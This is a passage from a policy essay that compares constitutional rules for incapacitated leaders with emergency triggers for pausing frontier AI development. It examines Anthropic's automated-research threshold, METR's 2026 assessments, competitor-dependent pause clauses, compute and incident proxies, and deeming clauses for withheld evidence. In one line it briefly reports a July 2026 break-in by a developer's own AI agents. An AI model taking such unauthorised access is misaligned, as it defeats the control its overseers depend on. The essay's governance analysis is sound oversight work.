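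This reading suits hidden conditions because it does not require a document that only the evidence holder can supply. But the clinic also expects the officials to consult medical experts familiar with the president's condition, who are usually the president's own doctors. *Can the Twenty-fifth Amendment Deal with a Disabled President?* objects to this dependence. The amendment provides no way to get a dispassionate medical opinion, and White House physicians have such a strong conflict of interest that they have more often helped to conceal a president's condition than to reveal it. Under the clinic's reading, Lansing could have relied on the unsigned bills and the notes in Edith Wilson's handwriting, but he would still have had to go back to Dr Grayson.

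A vague condition is tolerable when whoever decides whether it has been met is independent and well informed. Bayh and his colleagues could leave "unable" undefined in the Twenty-Fifth Amendment because they had an elected Congress decide disputes. An AI company that writes "if a model becomes dangerous" and has its own board decide disputes has a similarly vague condition but no independent decider. Courts can't be relied on to supply the missing definition either, since American judges tend to leave such questions to the other branches.

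### Why nobody has used section 4

Presidents have used section 3 four times, always for a few hours around a medical procedure: Ronald Reagan in 1985 (though his letter denied that he was invoking it), George W. Bush in 2002 and 2007, and Joe Biden. A president who steps aside voluntarily can return without anyone's agreement, and the drafters expected this to make presidents less reluctant to use section 3. A developer might also report its own problems more readily if it could resume work quickly, but easy return only suits problems that have an obvious end, as a medical procedure does.

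No vice president has invoked section 4. When a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, his aides discussed it at the hospital and at the White House, but dropped the idea when they heard that surgery had gone well. Vice President Bush, whose consent the amendment requires, was not there. In 1987 an aide wrote a memorandum calling Reagan "inattentive and inept" and suggesting section 4. Howard Baker, the new chief of staff, watched the president at a meeting, found him alert and dismissed the memorandum. Baker may well have been right, but one meeting is a poor test of a condition that can vary from day to day, as Brezhnev's did. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, Betsy DeVos, the education secretary, reportedly favoured using section 4, the only department head known to have done so.

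The officials who would have to act are the president's political allies, and the president appointed most of them. A commission at the Miller Center, a research institute on the presidency, concluded in 1988 that cabinet members would be "overly reluctant" to admit publicly that a president had any deficiency. Goldstein, quoted by Neale, thinks that vice presidents have historically erred towards timidity more than aggression. The other officials cannot act without the vice president, and the Twenty-Fifth Amendment provides no alternative if the vice president is also ill or the post is vacant.

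Applying the procedure to the facts of 1919 supports Goldstein's view that a case like Wilson's would still be a "relatively taxing challenge." There were ten departments then, so Vice President Marshall would have needed six secretaries to sign, days after Grayson had assured them that the president's mind was clear. If they had signed, the household could have sent a one-line reply with a shaky signature. The vice president and secretaries would then have had four days to repeat their declaration, still without a diagnosis. Republicans controlled both houses but were far short of two-thirds in either, so many Democrats would have had to vote against their own president. A performance like the one Wilson gave for Senator Fall might have been enough for him to keep his powers.

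The amendment would still have been an improvement, because it would have given Marshall a procedure to follow and the president's powers while Congress debated. But it would not have given anyone access to Wilson's bedroom to see how ill he was.

### France: sixty deputies may ask about a candidate but not a president

Under Article 7 of the French constitution, a sick president keeps every power until the Constitutional Council rules, so the president loses nothing by delay. The Council decides by an absolute majority of its members. If it finds the president incapacitated, the president of the Senate takes over but cannot call a referendum or dissolve the National Assembly. If the Council declares the incapacity permanent, an election normally follows 20 to 35 days later. A scheming successor would gain little from such a short and restricted time in office.

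Only the government can refer a president's incapacity to the Council. This is the procedure's weak point, and it looks odd beside the rest of the constitution. When a presidential candidate falls ill, Article 7 applies the referral rules for ordinary legislation, which let sixty deputies or sixty senators refer the case. They have no such right when the person is already president. Article 16, on emergency powers, provides for even broader review. In the text published by the Assemblée nationale, the head of either chamber, sixty deputies or sixty senators can ask the Council after thirty days whether the emergency still exists. After sixty days, the Council must examine the question without being asked.

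French reformers have suggested that the heads of the two chambers, or a group of members, should also be able to refer a president's incapacity. The main objection is that such a referral would look like a plot. Ossoukine, in *Du pouvoir de la maladie à la maladie du pouvoir*, notes that people discussed using Article 7 during the illnesses of Pompidou, Mitterrand and Chirac, but nobody used it. Citing the former prime minister Édouard Balladur, he suggests that using it against Mitterrand could have looked like a manoeuvre by the president's opponents to win the next election.

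That is a drawback, but the Council would still have to rule, and a baseless referral would embarrass the people who made it. Article 16 also suggests a way to avoid the problem, which is to hold reviews on a fixed date so that nobody has to make an accusation. The chief executive's favourite model would then come up for review even if a safety officer hesitated to report it.

Anyone making a referral would also need evidence, so a wider right of referral would help less if the people who know the facts may not disclose them. When Mitterrand's doctor, Claude Gubler, published the truth about the president's cancer, the French courts found against him for breaching medical confidentiality, and he was struck off the medical register.

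### Nigeria: acting on a missing letter

Nigeria's 1999 constitution had a rule much like section 3 of the US Twenty-fifth Amendment. Under section 145, the vice president took over when the president wrote to the leaders of the legislature that he was going on vacation or was unable to do his job, but the section had no provision for a president who didn't send that letter.

On 23 November 2009 President Umaru Yar'Adua flew to Saudi Arabia for treatment of a heart condition without sending a letter to hand over power, so Vice President Goodluck Jonathan had no clear authority to act in his place. Section 144 of the constitution also allowed two-thirds of the cabinet to declare the president incapable, after which a panel of five doctors, including his personal physician, would check the claim. But the ministers owed their posts to Yar'Adua. When a court ordered them in January 2010 to consider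 the matter, they resolved that he was not incapable.

That month the BBC broadcast a short telephone interview in which Yar'Adua said he was recovering and hoped to return. On 9 February, eleven weeks after his departure, the legislature made Jonathan acting president, with the Senate treating the interview as equivalent to the missing letter. This reasoning was legally weak, since Yar'Adua had not written anything or handed over power. The move succeeded mainly because nobody who could resist it chose to. Yar'Adua came home at night two weeks later, never appeared in public again and died in May.

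The legislature then rewrote section 145 to require the president to send the letter. If he is unable to send it or fails to within 21 days, each house can, by a simple majority, empower the vice president to act until the president writes that he is available again.

The legislators need to know only whether a letter has arrived, which a clerk can tell them. They don't have to establish what is wrong with the president's heart. A mistake does little harm, because a healthy president who loses his powers by forgetting to write can recover them with a later letter. Of the designs discussed here, this one does most to remove the advantage of the party that holds the evidence. The same approach would work for an AI developer whose test report is overdue.

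However, when a president falls ill at home, people can dispute when the 21 days began. The rule also does not ensure that the public learns the truth about the president's health, even when power is transferred. Bikoro, in *Réflexions sur un tabou du constitutionnalisme africain*, recalls that a later president, Muhammadu Buhari, spent more than four months of 2017 in London for medical reasons, after his office had mentioned an ear infection. Buhari handed over to his vice president in writing, so the government kept working, but Nigerians did not learn what was wrong with him.

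A household that wants to hide a leader's incapacity can also supply the letter. Abdelaziz Bouteflika of Algeria had a stroke in 2013 and won re-election the next year in a wheelchair, with a voice that Bikoro calls barely audible. Algerians then heard from him mostly through written messages until 2019, when street protests forced him out as he prepared to run again. Those messages would have satisfied a rule that required only a letter, so an AI clause needs to specify what an overdue report must contain and who must vouch for it.

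### New Jersey: six months of absence

New Jersey's 1947 constitution uses a longer period, six continuous months. If a governor is absent from the state for that long, or unable to work because of mental or physical disability, the office "shall be deemed vacant". Two-thirds of all the members of each house must first pass a resolution stating the ground, and the state's supreme court must then hold a hearing and find the ground proved. Another official exercises the governor's powers in the meantime.

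The absence part is easy to prove because anyone can count days, but a governor can defeat it by coming home for a weekend in the fifth month, which interrupts the period. It would not have applied to Wilson, who spent his illness inside the White House. The disability part would cover him, but it requires the legislature to prove a hidden condition from records that the governor's doctors hold.

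Six months is a reasonable wait before ending someone's career for good. It would be far too long for an AI trigger, since a developer could train and replace a model in that time. A fixed period works better as a ground for a short suspension, where the period can be brief because the consequence is mild.

### Medical boards and patients who refuse to see them

Some constitutions have outside doctors help investigate whether a president is incapacitated. In Kenya, a quarter of the members of the National Assembly can propose an investigation, and a majority must support it. The chief justice then appoints a tribunal of three doctors, a lawyer and a nominee of the president, which has 14 days to report. The president stays in charge throughout. Under Zambia's constitution, as amended in 2016, the president by contrast stops exercising executive powers once two-thirds of the legislators vote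 for an investigation and the chief justice informs the president. While a medical board investigates, the vice president steps in but cannot make appointments or dissolve the legislature.

Kenya makes an investigation easier to start and lets the president stay in office while it runs, whereas Zambia suspends the president immediately but requires many more votes. Either approach is coherent. An AI emergency trigger should not combine a high threshold for starting an investigation with no restrictions during it, because that would give the developer both the time and the means to finish the disputed model.

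A medical board also needs the patient to attend. Article 53 of Bangladesh's constitution covers a president who refuses. After a majority of all members of parliament sign a motion to remove the president for incapacity, the Speaker asks the president to be examined by a medical board within ten days. If the president attends, parliament must give the board a chance to report before voting. If the president does not attend, parliament may vote without a medical opinion. Removal requires two-thirds of all members in either case, so refusing the examination does not count as proof of illness, but it does not delay the vote.

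The U.S. House of Representatives' *Commission on Presidential Capacity* (2026), a pending bill that Representative Jamie Raskin introduced in April, would create a standing commission of 17 members: eight doctors (four of them psychiatrists), eight former senior officials and a chair. Serving officials, federal employees and members of the armed forces could not sit on it. If a party leader failed to appoint members, the commission would go ahead without them, so nobody could stall it by leaving seats empty. On an order from Congress, it would examine the president within 72 hours and report within another 72. If the president refused to be examined, the commission would have to take the refusal "into consideration" in reaching its conclusion.

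This is the mildest form of adverse inference, because the commissioners could give the refusal a great deal of weight or almost none. A more basic limitation of the bill is that section 4 requires the vice president to join any declaration, so a commission that found the president unfit could not transfer the president's powers if the vice president objected. A president could also veto the bill, as Neale notes of any such proposal.

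American lawyers who draft family trusts are bolder. A trust puts property in the hands of a trustee, often the elderly person who set it up, and names a successor in case the trustee loses capacity. The following wording is invented but uses a common device:

> A trustee is incapacitated if two licensed physicians certify it in writing. If a trustee neither attends an examination nor releases the results within 14 days of a written request, the trustee is deemed incapacitated until a physician certifies otherwise.

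The second sentence contains a deeming clause, a cure period and a release condition. The family does not have to prove dementia. The trustee can end the matter by seeing a doctor, but one who declines can lose control of the property even if nobody has made a finding about their mental capacity.

Unlike section 4, the law on powers of attorney, in which one person authorises another to manage their affairs, can give whoever decides on incapacity access to the evidence. Under a uniform act that many American states have adopted, the person whom the signatory chooses to make that decision can also obtain the signatory's medical records.

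Constitutions have good reasons not to go this far. If they did, the opposition could demand a new examination every month until the president lost patience and refused. A trustee, by contrast, accepted the clause while healthy, and only one family's money is at stake. Even so, a carelessly drafted trust form may let a successor who wants control request the examination. A better form gives that right to someone with nothing to gain. An AI developer applying for a licence resembles the trustee more than the president, because it can read the terms beforehand and negotiate limits on who may demand a test and how often.

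### Tunisia: seven signatures

Any rule that makes it easier to remove a leader also makes abuse easier, and Tunisia is the standard example. Habib Bourguiba had led the country since independence and was president for life. By 1987 he was 84 and, by many accounts, in failing health. The constitution made the prime minister president if the incumbent died, resigned or became absolutely incapable, but it named no one to decide on incapacity. The prime minister, Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, was a general who also ran the interior ministry and had been in the post for five weeks.

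During the night of 6 November, Ben Ali got seven doctors to sign a certificate stating that Bourguiba could no longer govern. Accounts of that night describe officials summoning the doctors to sign without examining Bourguiba. In the morning Ben Ali announced on national radio that Bourguiba's senility and worsening health, "based on a medical report", obliged him to declare the president incapable. Bikoro calls this a kind of "medical coup". Ben Ali ruled until 2011. Bourguiba lived under guard until 2000, more than twelve years after the doctors signed.

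Tunisia's constitution, like the US Constitution in Wilson's time, did not say who decides whether a president is incapacitated, so the outcome depended on who was willing to act. Vice President Marshall did not try to take over from Wilson, but Prime Minister Ben Ali had President Bourguiba declared unfit and took office himself.

Requiring an examination would have been the easiest safeguard. A certificate should record when each doctor saw the patient and what the doctor found, and someone other than the successor should choose the doctors, as the chief justice does in Kenya. These rules would have made the episode harder to stage, though a man who controlled the police could perhaps have intimidated seven other doctors too.

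Section 4 of the US Twenty-Fifth Amendment would have forced Ben Ali to find allies in the cabinet and given Bourguiba a right to reply. But that right does little for a man under guard unless someone independent can visit him and deliver his reply. A vote in parliament might not have saved him either, since his own party held every seat and many Tunisians were relieved to see him go.

The French limits on the successor might have mattered more than any of these. Ben Ali took over with full powers and ran unopposed in an election 17 months later. If he had faced a contested election within 35 days, and had been unable to dissolve parliament in the meantime, the certificate would have been much less useful to him. He could still have seized power without a certificate, but he evidently wanted one, and a stricter procedure would have denied him the appearance of legality.

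The equivalent danger in AI is that a rival, or a government with a grudge, could use a trigger to halt a competitor. The people who certify that a model is dangerous should have tested it themselves, and the party that benefits from the stop should not choose them. A pause agreement could also follow the French approach to the successor and require a developer that calls for a rival's suspension to suspend its own comparable work until the decider rules.

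The table sets the systems side by side, with Tunisia as Ben Ali applied its rule.

| System | Initiator | Decider | Interim rule | Treatment of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 4 | Vice president and a majority of department heads | Congress, by two-thirds of each house, if the president objects | Vice president holds the powers | A president who does not reply stays out; after a reply, inaction by the department heads or Congress restores the president |
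| France, Article 7 | Government only | Constitutional Council, by absolute majority | President keeps all powers until the ruling | If the government says nothing, the president stays |
| Nigeria, amended section 145 | Legislature, after 21 days without a letter | Each house, by simple majority | President keeps the powers until the vote; the vice president then acts until the president writes | The missing letter is itself the ground for acting |
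| New Jersey | Two-thirds of all members of each house | State supreme court | Another official exercises the powers | Six months' continuous absence counts as a vacancy |
| Kenya | A quarter of the assembly proposes; a majority supports | Tribunal, then the assembly | President keeps the powers | Delay favours the president, but the tribunal has only 14 days |
| Zambia | Two-thirds of legislators | Medical board, which reports back to the legislature | President suspended; vice president has reduced powers | Delay hurts the president |
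| Bangladesh, Article 53 | A majority of all members of parliament | Two-thirds of all members | President stays until the vote | Refusing examination lets parliament vote without a medical opinion |
| Trust wording | Whoever may request an examination | Two physicians | Trustee keeps control for 14 days | Refusal counts as incapacity |
| Tunisia, 1987 | Prime minister | Prime minister, citing seven doctors | Prime minister took full powers at once | The president had no procedure for replying |

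## Choosing the event that sets off the clause

A missing letter, rather than the president's illness, triggers Nigeria's amended section 145. Anyone drafting an emergency trigger can similarly choose between the hidden condition itself, such as a model's ability to automate AI research, and an observable proxy, such as an overdue report or a very large training run.

A clause that names the hidden condition as its trigger covers dangerous models however they came about and excludes harmless ones. But somebody has to show that the condition exists, and the developer holds the evidence. A proxy for the condition is much easier to prove, but it will sometimes stop harmless work and sometimes miss a dangerous model.

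### Five kinds of event

| Event | How early it fires | How a developer could avoid it | Who can measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold, such as "can automate AI research" | Before any harm, if the tests are good | Test half-heartedly, or read the definition narrowly | Mostly the developer |
| Compute, such as a training run above a fixed size | Before training starts, if the developer must declare the run | Split the run, or get more capability from the same compute | The developer, with partial records at chip and cloud suppliers |
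| Elapsed time, such as a review every six months | On a known date, whatever the danger | Dispute when the period began | Anyone with a calendar |
| Incident, such as a break-in by the developer's own agents | After something has gone wrong | Call it minor, or keep it inside the company | The victim, if the victim is an outsider |
| Procedural failure, such as a missed report | The day after the deadline | File an empty report on time | Whoever was expecting the report |

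A trigger tied to growth in training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, can miss gains in capability, because capability can rise faster than compute. The appeal of such a trigger is that chips are bulky and suppliers know who bought them. For 11 weeks between August and October 2026, METR evaluators examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that they were confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration they found, which means a compute trigger would have missed it.

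Dates are the easiest events to prove. Anthropic's first safety policy required a round of tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late. Few arguments about capability will be that clear-cut. Anthropic also lengthened the interval to six months, because the shorter one had pushed its teams towards frequent tests at the expense of better ones. Any rule based on dates has this weakness, since teams can meet a deadline with shallow work.

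Incidents come late, but they need less interpretation than capabilities do. A clause that named a break-in by the developer's own agents as its trigger would have fired in July 2026, whether or not OpenAI's model had reached the company's "critical" tier.

### Anthropic's threshold, read as a drafter would read it

Capability thresholds are still the usual choice, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains one of the most detailed. The policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Its threshold for automated research can be met in two ways.

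One is a model that could "fully substitute" for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of 5. This is a very high bar. A model that could replace nineteen out of twenty researchers would not meet it, and neither would one that could replace all of them at six times the cost, even though a company in a hurry might pay that. A model could also meet the bar because computing became cheaper, without getting any better at research.

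The other way is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, and it has several conditions:

1. Anthropic must "observe or expect" double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities.
2. The comparison is with two baselines, and progress has to be double both. One is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
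3. It must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute.
4. Continuing the trend must seem likely to bring still greater acceleration.

Doubling means making two years of normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so "effective" compute grows 9-fold. Doubling would therefore require a gain of roughly 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year.

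That is a much bigger change than doubling what each researcher gets done. If compute still only triples in the year, algorithms have to improve 81 ÷ 3 = 27 times, or three normal years of algorithmic progress. Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments matter equally, so tripling the pace takes about nine times the labour. Cotra's own range is four to nine times the labour at the start, rising to perhaps ten as the easy ideas run out. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that the threshold comes late, because AI may already have sped up the researchers tenfold by the time overall progress has doubled.

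Anthropic itself applies the test, since the threshold is met "if we determine" that it is. The duties that follow also depend on Anthropic's own conclusions. It must publish an analysis of a risky in-house model within 30 days of determining that the model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones. It must obtain an outside review of a heavily redacted risk report if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk assessment. Even when a company acts in good faith, slow deliberation can delay duties that begin only once it reaches a determination.

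An outside event would be a better start for the 30 days. In its work at Anthropic, METR relied on the date each model became available to most employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) calls this one of the most useful dates in the assessment. Company records would show that date, hundreds of people would remember it, and nobody would have to judge how capable the model was.

The definition has also changed. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the research threshold then in force, but that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. It clarified the new threshold in April and revised it again in July to exclude cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays level. Anthropic's reason was that such a trend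 might continue without accelerating. The reasoning is reasonable, but the change means that AI could do an enormous share of the research without crossing the threshold.

Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It also says that earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter consequences might be sensible, but it has not added any.

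### What happened when the numbers came close to two

The threshold had its first real test within months. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and described exceeding 2 as plausible. METR, which read both versions, calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a factor of 1.97.

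In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR's separate measurement did not settle the matter. Most of its team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The main analysis put the increase at 1.9 times, but different assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Adding other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Lorica. A slow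 period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later rise look steeper than it was. A developer that wanted to stay under 2 could therefore have found a defensible method for doing so, as could a rival that wanted to put the figure well over 2.

Readers cannot choose between the methods for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Cotra, a METR employee who took no part in the assessment and saw only the public text, thought the threshold had already been crossed.

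Anthropic reached the same conclusion four days later, in the papers for its stock market flotation. Zinner compared three versions of one paragraph in them. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November, it said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. On 9 November, it had published its assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Both statements can be true, because the assessment covers a single model while the determination is about a trend. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

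The word "expect" was useful here because a clause limited to observed progress would have let Anthropic wait for more benchmark results after the research that produced them was already over. A drafter should keep the word but also require the developer to file its forecasts with an outside party. Anthropic has not told the public which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when it expects it.

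The episode does not prove that developers will declare their own thresholds met, because Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause in February. Meeting the threshold now leads to a programme of security research, logging of all critical development work, alignment testing and published reports, and Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications". The determination would have cost Anthropic far more if it had required the company to stop training immediately. The company does seem to see a gap here. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that, in its October roadmap, Anthropic promises a policy framework on the pace of research.

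### Delays that depend on competitors

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, described in Appendix A of the policy. Both depend on what other companies are doing.

In the first case, Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model past the research threshold, and it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. It will then delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, it has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to have one, can make that strong argument. Anthropic will then delay until its own protections are at least as good, as far as it can tell.

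Suppose that one competitor is about four months behind and nobody outside knows how good its safeguards are. Neither promise applies, because Anthropic lacks both clear evidence that it is alone and strong evidence that the competitor is safe. This is roughly the normal state of the industry, since each company hides its unreleased models from the others. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but that is not a commitment.

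The hidden condition here concerns a third party, and missing evidence always favours carrying on. A drafter who wanted the opposite result could keep the exception and reverse the default, so that the developer delays unless it has clear evidence that a less careful competitor is about to build a comparable model. The developer would then have a reason to look for that evidence.

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more direct arrangement called coordinated pausing. When one developer's model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities, that developer pauses certain work and the others, once notified, pause related work too. Everyone resumes once adequate precautions are in place. This weakens one motive for concealment, because reporting a bad result no longer puts a developer behind its rivals. But a company that has fallen behind could report a doubtful failure to halt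 the leaders, so someone with no stake in the race needs to confirm the failure.

### How firmly other developers have committed themselves

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define the same danger differently. OpenAI's April 2025 framework set the critical level of self-improvement at either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. A fivefold speed-up comes later than Anthropic's doubling, but it is harder to argue about, and the 2024 baseline is fixed. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework referred to progress "substantially" faster than in the past, which leaves the company to decide what counts as substantial.

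*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic comparison of such documents. It scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and supports each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Its standard includes a complete if-then commitment, fixed in advance and backed by a pause.

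Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Most companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing or would pause "as appropriate", and it was unclear who had the final say. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. The scores are low partly because the criteria, which one of the study's authors had helped to devise, were demanding. Even a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 54%. The scores also measure only what companies wrote, and a company may behave better or worse than its documents suggest. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy.

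The wording of these commitments matters more now that some laws refer to them. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million if it violates its own framework. A company that promised only to consider a pause can stay within the law by considering one briefly and deciding against it.

### Bank capital: a threshold that fired too late

Banking has a much longer record with numerical triggers. A bank's capital is what it owns minus what it owes. After hundreds of American savings institutions collapsed in the 1980s, Congress passed a law in 1991 that required regulators to sort banks into five categories by capital and take harsher steps as a bank fell into lower ones. The law left regulators less room to wait and hope that a bank would recover. But the capital figure comes largely from the bank's own books, so a bank that is slow to admit that its borrowers will not repay looks healthier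 than it is.

The financial crisis of 2007 tested the system. *Bank Regulation* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that more than 300 banks had failed, at a cost of almost $60 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Every bank that went through the process for low capital and then failed cost the fund money. Relative to the banks' assets, those losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through it.

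That comparison leaves out the banks that raised more capital and survived, and regulators told GAO that the process had encouraged some to do so. The evidence that the capital trigger comes too late is stronger. Trouble with a bank's loans, earnings or management usually appears before its capital falls, and by the time capital falls, the bank may be past saving. More than 80% of the failed banks had been on a regulator's watch list, for over a year on average. In many cases the regulators took no enforcement action, or acted only in the last days before the bank hit the capital trigger or failed.

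GAO tested other measures and found that a bank's loan quality and ready cash were important predictors of failure. It recommended additional triggers that would force earlier action, and the regulators generally agreed. According to the consultancy FedFin, the regulators never rewrote the triggers, and it links this to the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023. FedFin is not a neutral source, because it had lobbied for the change.

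Benchmark scores, like bank capital, change late. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence on acceleration "is derived from lagging indicators". The equivalent of loan quality would be a measure of the research process that changes earlier. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI help they now try far more ideas. Experiments per researcher would be a crude measure, and a developer could inflate or deflate it, but it might change months before benchmark scores do. Staff opinion is less promising. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about twelve times faster, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

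### Limits that need no finding of danger

Some proposals avoid capability thresholds almost entirely. In *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August on behalf of the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) propose four options, which they call tentative and developed in about a week. The options are standing limits, but an emergency trigger could switch any of them on, and a breach of one would itself be a trigger event.

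| Option | The rule | What an auditor would have to see |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | No improvement of frontier models, for example by spending all compute on running models for outside users | Every large cluster of chips, and proof that none is training |
| Compute shares | At least 70% of compute for outside users and 25% for safety work done in the open | The full stock of chips, records of what each was doing, and the published code and results |
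| Delay on research use | AI research may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | The date each model was finished, and logs of which models the researchers use |
| Risk cap | For example, less than 1% existential risk per month | The developer's whole safety argument, and enough evidence to judge it |

The compute shares would leave 5% for everything else, including secret work on stronger models. An auditor would struggle to tell safety research from disguised capability research, so for the safety share Lifland and colleagues ask only whether the company has published the code and outputs, with limited exceptions. A company is unlikely to publish its best ideas for stronger models. The 70% share is easier to abuse because a developer could sell computing time to a friendly firm that does research on its behalf. The auditor would therefore need to know who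 the large customers are. A developer could also evade both shares by using an undeclared data centre.

Checking the nine-month delay takes more than comparing dates, because a developer can keep training a model after it is "finished". The rule would need to restart the delay after further training. The auditor would also have to separate AI research from ordinary programming, which is not easy when the same engineers do both with the same model.

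Lifland and colleagues regard the risk cap as the ideal, because it would reward a company for choosing safer methods. It also depends more on judgement than the other options do, and they accept that a malicious or incompetent government could misuse it. With a risk cap, the drafter again faces the hidden condition and must also put a percentage on it. They suggest starting with the simple options and moving to the harder ones, using either the compute shares or the delay but not both.

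### The objection that proxies stop harmless work

Every proxy in this section would catch innocent developers. A large training run may produce a model that is good at translation and little else, and a nine-month delay would deny researchers a better tool whether or not the tool was dangerous. Developers will lobby, with some justification, against a rule that stops harmless work. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects that if a model technically crosses a company's threshold in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore the event.

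Anthropic's history partly supports him. Its first policy treated a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help as a reason for stricter protections. In October 2024 the company decided that the levels of ability it had chosen did not justify those protections, and turned the threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, the company would test the model further and speed up its preparations for stronger safeguards.

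A proxy can trigger an inspection, and only what the inspectors find would stop the work. This structure is a good answer to the objection, though critics could call it a retreat. Suppose a proxy catches ten models, one of them dangerous. If each catch means a three-month halt, the nine harmless projects lose 27 months between them. If each catch means a one-week inspection during which work continues, they face nine weeks of inconvenience in total. The proxy can then be broad and apply early, since a false alarm does little harm.

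A layered trigger might run as follows:

1. A proxy, such as the date a model reaches most of the staff, gives an outside inspector the right to test it.
2. A worrying result, or an inconclusive one, restricts the model's use in AI research for a short fixed period.
3. A finding that the model has the dangerous capability stops further training.

Inspections take up scarce skilled people and expose trade secrets. If the model is dangerous, letting work continue during the test also prolongs the danger by another week. In the last step, somebody must still establish that the hidden condition has been met, though by then an outsider has had access to the model.

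The banks' watch list gave regulators an early and fairly accurate signal, but in many cases they did nothing because no rule required them to act. The first step of an AI trigger can fail the same way if the clause says only that an inspector "may" test the model, since a busy or friendly inspector can then choose not to. "Shall test within 14 days" is safer wording.

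## Making silence and refusal count

An inspector who must test a model within 14 days still needs the developer to provide access. If the developer refuses, sends only half the files, or never answers, an ordinary clause leaves the inspector with nothing to report, and training continues. A clause can prevent this by making the missing evidence itself the trigger. The developer must then show by a set deadline that the model lacks the dangerous capability, or stop training the next day.

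If a clause requires a stop when a test result is withheld, a developer with a bad result gains nothing by hiding it, because disclosing it would also lead to a stop. A developer with a good result will want to hand it over. Nigeria's 21-day rule for absent presidents works this way, as do rules in nuclear safeguards, drug regulation, securities law and lending.

### Inference, deeming and duty

Suppose a developer has ignored a request for the results of a capability test. A drafter has three ways to make that matter.

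| Device | Sample wording | What someone still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse inference | "If the developer does not produce the results, the decider may infer that they would show the capability." | Whether to draw the inference, and how much weight to give it |
| Deeming clause | "If the developer does not produce the results within 14 days of a request, the decider shall deem the model to have the capability until the developer produces them." | Whether the results arrived in time |
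| Free-standing duty to report | "The developer shall produce the results within 14 days, or pay a fine of up to $1 million." | Whether the results arrived, and how large the fine should be |

Courts have drawn adverse inferences for centuries. In the English case of *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith for valuation. The goldsmith's apprentice removed the stones and returned the empty setting. The boy could not prove what the stones were worth. The chief justice told the jury to assume they were the finest that would fit the socket unless the goldsmith produced them. The size of the socket limited the inference, and an AI decider needs a similar limit. If a developer refuses to discuss a small model trained on a few dozen chips, nobody should infer that the model can automate AI research.

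Modern courts can be more forgiving. Since a 2015 change to the American federal rules, a judge may tell a jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that lost them, but only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that lost training logs or test scores through carelessness would escape the presumption. A drafter who wants the presumption to cover careless losses has to write that into the clause.

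A deeming clause, like the one in the family trust, avoids the argument about intent because the decider only has to find that the deadline has passed. This makes the clause quick to apply and hard to obstruct, but it will sometimes apply to a developer that had nothing to hide.

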